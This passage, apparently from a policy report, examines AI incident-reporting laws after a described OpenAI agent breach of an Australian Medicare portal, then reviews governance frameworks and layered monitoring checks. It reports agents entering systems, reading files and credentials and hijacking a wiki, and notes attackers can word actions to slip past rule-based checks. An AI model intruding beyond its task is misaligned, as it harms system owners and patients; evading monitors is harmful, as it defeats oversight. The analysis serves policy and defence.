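| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
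| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
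| Australian Privacy Act | Breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | Information Commissioner and the people affected | February 2018 |
| Australian Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Cyber incident affecting a critical asset | 12 hours if the impact is significant; otherwise 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency | 2022 for most assets |

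Article 73 does not cover the Medicare breach, because the model was not a high-risk system on the EU market. Article 55 comes closer, since it applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 55, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of 15 days and two days, though Fortune (2026) attributes them to the article itself. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Lawyers could argue over whether that includes a breach that a model commits against someone else, and whether the duty extends to an experimental model that the company never intended to sell. The breach also caused none of the listed harms, unless the loss of source code and credentials amounts to serious harm to property.

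OpenAI has reported at least one other incident to the European Commission. According to Fortune, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked, but would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met any deadline.

According to the same article, no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's law had been in force for eight months by then, but the Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California therefore did not require a report unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have led to the same result.

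Australian law fails for a different reason. The Privacy Act and the infrastructure law place the duty to report on whoever holds the data or operates the asset, so OpenAI would have had no duty under either. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* describes the infrastructure law as requiring certain operators to report cyber incidents. A portal of aggregate medical statistics probably doesn't meet the threshold for reporting under either law. Even if it did, Services Australia could not have reported a breach it did not know about. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

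If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email. A 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August, 14 days before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the breach because it searched its old records. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. A reporting law therefore needs a separate duty to monitor and a way to check that the monitoring works.

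### Organisations that nobody has to tell

A company that buys an AI system can ask for prompt notice in the contract. Services Australia had no such contract for this model and could not have known that the model existed. Most of the laws in the table would not have ensured that the agency was notified, because under them the developer reports to a regulator in Brussels, Sacramento or New York. California also exempts these reports from its public-records law and does not require officials to pass them on to an agency in Canberra.

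Suppose an agent breaks into the booking system of a small clinic in Perth and copies patients' names. The clinic needs to know when it happened, which files the agent opened and whom to call. The Privacy Act also requires the clinic to assess a suspected breach and warn its patients if serious harm is likely, but it can't begin until somebody gives it a reason to suspect one. If the developer reports only to its home regulator, the clinic may never warn its patients.

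People hit by a robotaxi know there was a collision, but an intrusion can leave no visible damage, and the traces in a website's logs may disappear as the owner deletes old records. Other people can also still exploit the weakness. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By comparison, 29 days seems a long time to keep quiet about a vulnerability, although the 10-hour figure doesn't measure the danger here because nobody has shown that outsiders knew of the portal's weakness.

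OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. With so many potential victims, a duty to notify affected organisations directly seems much more practical than relying on regulators to find and contact each one.

The public should be told about a breach even when the victim already has been. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An agency may have good reasons for this, such as needing time to fix the portal, but it also has an interest in avoiding embarrassment, which patients who wonder whether Medicare is secure do not share.

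### How early is too early?

Developers have a reasonable case for checking possible incidents before they notify anyone. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said that it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If such a search flagged possible intrusions at 1,000 organisations and only 100 were real, notifying all of them immediately would send 900 organisations looking for intrusions that never happened, and their security staff might ignore the next warning.

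Early publicity can also help attackers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. Staff validate the finding, an engineer reviews it, and OpenAI normally sends it privately through the recipient's preferred channel. The Medicare email seems to reflect the same practice, since it described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for such reports. The procedure works well when a researcher has only noticed a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already entered the portal, and the agency needed to find out quickly what it had accessed.

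Both arguments support a short check and a private first message, but neither justifies waiting until all the facts are known. Cybersecurity law deals with incomplete facts by splitting the report into stages. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and hospitals, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. Similarly, Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention requires the country where an accident happens to notify the other countries concerned, such as those where the aircraft was registered and built, without waiting for missing information.

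OpenAI could have followed the same practice in mid-August. Its first message could have included the portal's name, the date, a phone number and a warning that the agent had read internal files. The company could have reported the finding about credentials later, once staff had reached it. Kwon conceded this at the hearing, saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

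Companies also worry that regulators or claimants will use an early report against them. Aviation in the United States has partly addressed this problem by letting pilots report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a scheme run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but crimes and accidents are not covered. AI developers could have a similar arrangement for near misses, such as an agent that tries to enter a locked system and fails. It would be harder to justify for a completed intrusion, where a waiver could leave the victim paying for the damage. A fairer rule might protect the contents of a prompt report but keep the company liable for what its agent did.

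### What the authorities did next

Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and announced a forensic investigation and an urgent review. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It has not released the full report, and Albanese cited national security as the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public therefore can't see what the review concluded about the portal's defences or the delays inside the government.

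Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review created no duty to report and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties.

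Another recommendation covers near misses and suggests protection for companies that report promptly, modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how regulators may use what an organisation tells the national cyber agencies about an attack. They mainly benefit the victims of attacks, so extending them to the company whose agent carried out the attack would be a considerable step.

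The review also asked officials to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its model caused harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Computer-crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish when a model chooses the action. The proposed offence would avoid that problem and give companies a reason to improve detection. Its effect would depend largely on what a court considered reasonable for an experimental model with access to the live internet.

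OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the Medicare breach cannot have prompted it.

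The Australian government has listed six obligations it may place on AI companies. They include security controls throughout development, which would cover experimental models, and rapid notice of incidents to the government. The list does not mention notifying the affected organisation. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about the Medicare incident quickly, but the clinic in Perth would still have had to wait for an official to pass the message on.

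## How the components combine, and what they do not reach

In the Medicare breach, the portal's refusals did not alert anyone, and nobody read OpenAI's own records of the intrusion for weeks. An organisation can have good components and still lack the connections between them. Two recent proposals are meant to supply those connections, one by treating governance as a feedback loop and the other by giving every deployment an official status.

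### A feedback loop with six layers

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, borrows from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Basir applies the same idea to an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it, and divides the work into six layers. In a hospital whose AI system ranks emergency patients by urgency, they would work roughly like this:

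1. Value grounding: the hospital turns "fairness" into a number, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups in the share of urgent cases missed.
2. Impact modelling: staff work out who could suffer and how, for instance because busy doctors stop questioning the ranking.
3. Design-time safeguards: engineers make the system pass uncertain cases to a doctor.
4. Behavioural feedback: the screen shows how uncertain each ranking is, and software tracks how often doctors accept rankings without review.
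5. Continuous auditing: analysts compare live results with the limits.
6. Governance: a board sets the limits, hears appeals and can order a rollback.

The board's decisions feed back into the first layer by changing its limits. These corrections are slower than the ones software makes.

Basir's sample scorecard has four limits. Fairness drift, or how far the system's outputs for a group have moved from their starting point, must not exceed 0.05. Autonomy, roughly the share of decisions that software does not make alone, must be at least 0.80. Explanations must score at least 4 out of 5 for clarity, and using the system must not take more mental effort than it did at the start.

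When a measurement crosses its limit, the organisation should make the smallest change that brings it back within the limit. It might slow or restrict a function, send more cases to people, return to an earlier version or escalate the problem to the board. In Basir's hospital example, the system performs worse for one group of patients while staff rely on it more. The board approves a partial rollback, has the system make fewer recommendations when it is uncertain, and orders retraining with more data about that group.

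The limits may allow more than an organisation expects. The scorecard measures drift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a welfare office approves 50 per cent of one group's applications, and a year later approves only 25 per cent of similar ones. The divergence is 0.049 with base-2 logarithms, which is below the limit, so approvals could halve without setting off the alarm. Drift is also zero for a system that has discriminated steadily since its first day, so only the separate limit on gaps between groups could reveal that discrimination.

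The autonomy limit depends on which decisions are considered automatic. Basir counts a decision as automatic if it happens "without meaningful human review, override opportunity, or contestability". If only human review makes a decision non-automatic, the online shop scores about 0.04, because its staff review 388 of its 10,000 daily refund requests. Reaching 0.80 would take 8,000 reviews a day and about 83 clerks. If an appeal form is enough, the shop can score 1.00 without hiring anyone.

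Basir offers worked illustrations, not results from a live system, and leaves working implementations to future research. Basir also warns that without trained auditors and clear procedures for rollback and appeal, such a framework could become "symbolic compliance".

### A status for every deployment

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) puts each deployment in one of five states: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance or blocked. A system that develops a fault loses its status and needs new evidence to regain it. This rule would have suited Waymo's school-bus problem, where the company released a fix and kept operating. California's freeway ban is close to Alsayed's "restricted" state, since it stopped one use and let the others continue.

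The state depends partly on a score:

score = α(1 − D) + β(1 − P) + γ(1 − N) + δ(1 − S)

D measures how much the assessment of the system varies between definitions of fairness. P and N are the gaps between groups in false positives and false negatives. S measures how sharply D changes when the company slightly adjusts the system's decision threshold. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1, and Alsayed sets them by judgement.

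Alsayed tried the method on a facial-analysis model and two retrained versions, using one public dataset.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in false negatives | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 0.694 | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Retrained on balanced batches of data | 79.9% | 0.424 | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Retrained to concentrate on hard cases | 75.1% | 0.701 | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

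The last version is less accurate than the original and has a slightly larger gap in false negatives, yet it receives a milder state, mainly because its results differ less across definitions of fairness. Equal weights give scores of 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50, and no single set of positive weights reproduces all three published scores.

Changing the decision threshold alone can change the deployment state. In another part of the test, deployment was labeled blocked at thresholds below 0.35 and deployable above 0.78. A company can therefore fix a problem quickly by adjusting the threshold, but it can also easily get a better label this way without improving the model.

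Neither proposal has been tested in live use, and Alsayed is affiliated with Ducaltus, an AI assurance firm. Alsayed's states seem easier to adopt than Basir's framework, because a clerk, a regulator and a customer can all understand a state such as "restricted". Basir's framework covers more, including the people who use a system and those it affects.

### What an extra check adds

Both designs rely on one safeguard catching what another misses. Suppose a company runs three checks on an agent's actions, and they miss 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. If the checks fail independently, all three miss 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.003 of the harmful actions, or 30 in every 10,000.

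Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases all three fail for a shared reason, and that in the rest they fail independently at the old rates. The share missed is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.003, or about 5.3 per cent. Roughly 530 harmful actions get through, 500 of them because of the shared cause.

A fourth check that misses 10 per cent of harmful actions would barely help if the same cause disabled it too, since 5.0 per cent would still get through. If that cause did not affect it, only about 0.5 per cent would get through. The company therefore gains much more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another similar one.

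Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect with 1,119 test actions, 560 of which a system should block. The checks were 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Each missed | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
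| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. For the two language models, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added only about a third of what an independent check would have. The rules and a model together were equivalent to about two independent checks.

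Using judges from different developers hardly helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with the others, each pair still counted as only about 1.3 checks on a strict count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. But it also found that more accurate models share more errors, so two excellent judges from rival companies may still miss the same things.

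Fixed rules do not solve the problem either. They missed 52.9 per cent on a set of actions they were not written for, mostly involving cloud services, credentials and databases. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the misses, but the new rules caught only actions that a panel of three language models would have caught anyway. A company that tested only the rules would have recorded an improvement, even though the system as a whole was no safer.

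Yang also developed the rule software, and the test included no attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can word an action so that the rules miss it, then try to fool the models that act as judges. Yang detected no link between the failures of the rules and those of the models, but could not establish that the failures were independent.

Outside the laboratory, checks can share other weaknesses. Doctronic's AI system and its doctors relied on the same patient information, and the airline guardrail and the rules for testing it contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades. A common employer can have a similar effect. If the engineer who writes a rule, the analyst who reads the logs and the manager who can stop the system all report to an executive who has promised a launch date, the company probably has fewer than three independent checks.

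### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and its software flags 0.4 per cent of them, or 4,000, for human review. At three minutes each, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which requires 25 people working eight hours without a break. To cover seven days a week with staff who work five, the company needs 35 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

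A small software change can overwhelm this team. If an update raises the flagged share to 0.5 per cent, 5,000 cases arrive each day and the reviewers can handle only 4,000. After a week they are 7,000 cases behind, and any agent waiting for an answer has stopped work. The reviewers could instead keep up by cutting the time per case to 2.4 minutes, but a dashboard that counts completed reviews would not show that change.

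The work is also monotonous. If 100 of the 4,000 flagged actions are harmful, a reviewer who sees 160 cases in a shift will see four harmful ones on average. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among routine ones, which suggests that reviewers could miss many of the harmful cases.

Whether an escalation counts as a success depends on the human reviewers. One model in Yang's test often escalated cases to human review instead of deciding them. It missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions if every escalation counted as a catch, but 9.8 per cent if none did. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise a 1.4 per cent miss rate to a company that has no reviewers and would see a rate of 9.8 per cent.

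The company could ask another language model to shorten the queue, but based on Yang's results, that model would probably dismiss some of the cases that people most need to see, because the other judges also found them hard. Raising the threshold for flagging takes fewer resources, but it moves harmful actions from the queue to the group that nobody checks. The remaining option is to restrict what the agents can do, for instance by removing their permission to delete files, so that fewer actions need review.

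### The connections a system needs

The online shop's guardrail might reject very small photo files of damaged goods because fraudsters used to send them. If a new phone then compresses its pictures heavily, the shop will begin to refuse honest customers.

If the weekly figures showing a rise in refusals go to someone who can change the rule, the fault lasts about a week. Otherwise the shop records the problem, but it continues. This connection is often missing. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The shop must also be able to remove a rule. In Basir's formal model, the board adds new or revised limits to the existing set, but on a literal reading nothing deletes the old ones, so the photograph rule would stay in force beside its replacement.

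A clerk who notices the pattern can pay refunds one by one, but the software refuses customers faster than the clerk can help them. Someone with the power to suspend the rule must therefore be available. The shop receives about 417 requests an hour, so if the fault appears in the evening and the only manager with that power returns ten hours later, the guardrail will have screened more than 4,000 requests by then.

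**From trials to law.** Suppose the shop had tested its agent in a regulatory sandbox, and the regulator had discovered how poorly photograph checks work with certain phones. Unless the regulator publishes the finding, the next shop will repeat the mistake, and legislators will not know about it when they decide whether to make the relaxed rules permanent. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical aid, a prototype developed in Finland with industrial partners that stores approval decisions and activity logs so that later projects can reuse and compare them. Because the prototype is a software platform and not a regulatory sandbox, it can preserve evidence but cannot require legislators to consider it.

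**From public review to norms.** A guardrail can work as intended and still enforce a bad rule. If the shop decides that customers without a smartphone can't claim for damaged goods, the guardrail will enforce that decision without triggering an alarm. Only people outside the shop are likely to object, and they need a way to change the norm as well as the software. Basir includes a council of affected people, which reports harms and advises on values, but a separate board approves the limits. Amsterdam's Participation Council had about the same power and could not stop the welfare model. A court or an elected body can overrule a company's board if the complaint reaches it.

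### Deployments that escape several components

All these connections work only if somebody knows about the deployment, can observe it and has authority over it. In four kinds of deployment, that condition fails for several components at once.

| Deployment | Monitoring | Guardrails | Human oversight | Regulatory sandbox | Societal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run privately | The developer receives no logs | The user can remove them | Only the user is present | The user has no reason to apply | Victims may not know which model harmed them |
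| Model used only by its developer | The developer keeps the logs | The developer can relax them | Reviewers work for the developer | The model may never go on sale | Outsiders may not know it exists |
| Agents with different owners | Each owner has half the record | Each owner checks its own agent | Nobody oversees the exchange | A trial usually covers one company | Victims may not know whom to blame |
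| Slow harm spread over many people | Each log looks normal | No single action breaks a rule | Reviewers judge single cases | The trial ends too early | Each person notices too little to complain |

**Open-weight models.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify a copy. A participant in the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract". Rao and colleagues report that people can retrain these models to produce sexual images of children, and that many organisations do not monitor for such violations of their terms.

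One possible remedy is for developers to review how others use their models. This requires ongoing funding and is hard when thousands of unconnected users hold copies. It may work with a company that builds a product on the model and wants to stay on good terms with the developer, but not with someone working alone at home.

Rules outside the model offer another partial answer. The policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues proposed in 2026 can check an agent whichever model it runs on, but only if the agent's owner installs the engine. Other people can also protect their own systems. For example, a bank can refuse a suspicious payment without knowing which model requested it. Neither approach helps when the harmful product is an image or text that doesn't pass through anyone else's system until the user shares it.

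**Internal use.** *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a report from Apollo Research, observed that governance of the most advanced systems inside the companies that build them "appears absent", and proposed a first framework to fill the gap. By January 2026 some laws addressed the danger of losing control of advanced models, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that they covered internal use incompletely, partly because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear. A company might, for example, describe a model its staff use every day as research. The paper also argues that internal use affects the public even if every released product is safe, because companies use their best systems to develop the next ones.

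Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report the capabilities of the models they deploy internally, how staff use them, what safety measures are in place and who governs them. Developers could publish this in the safety reports that accompany their models, or include it in the private periodic reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice require.

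A private report protects sensitive details, but only the authority that receives it can question it. Whether the report is public or private, the developer is describing its own conduct. An official might have learned from such a report in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI was training an experimental model with access to the live internet. But Services Australia would have received no warning from it, and it would not have shown what the model did in June, so periodic disclosures can supplement incident reports but can't replace them.

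**Interacting agents.** Suppose a customer's shopping agent discovers that the shop pays any claim under $20 that mentions a broken zip. The agent passes this on, and within a day hundreds of agents with different owners are making the same claim. Each claim looks ordinary, and the shop's shared record covers only its own agents.

Rao and colleagues point to a framework by South and colleagues that would extend OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting software access to an account, with credentials for individual agents. The shop could then tell agents apart and might notice that many of them use the same wording. But agent identifiers are still immature, and a user who wants to cheat would probably avoid them if the shop also accepts claims without one. Identifying agents also does not settle who is responsible when two agents each follow their owner's instructions and together cause harm.

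Basir suggests a different control for cooperating self-driving vehicles, requiring their estimates of the situation to differ by no more than a fixed amount. This would expose one car with a faulty sensor, but it would not help if every car used the same outdated map, since they would agree on the wrong road. The vehicles' owners would also have to share data, which competing companies may resist.

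**Slow and widespread harm.** Suppose a budgeting chatbot slightly encourages overconfidence, and the share of its users who miss a bill each month rises from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Among two million users, that is 10,000 more people missing a bill each month. No conversation contains an obvious error, and none of these people can know that they would otherwise have paid on time. Rao and colleagues point out that incident databases also have no good way to record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in each of them.

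Dai and colleagues, whose work the NIST report also cites, recommend making individual experiences integral to evaluation after release. Many weak reports together might reveal a pattern that no single incident would. But people will not report if the form is long or they have never heard of it. Those who blame themselves for the missed bill have no reason to look for a form.

Basir proposes measuring some gradual effects directly, for example with a meter that shows whether a recommendation system is narrowing what people read. This only works if someone has predicted the effect. To detect harms nobody predicted, researchers need to compare users with similar people who do not use the system. They would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the chatbot's effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The company can supply the users, but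 it has no records of people who never signed up. Banks and electricity companies hold the records of those people's missed bills.
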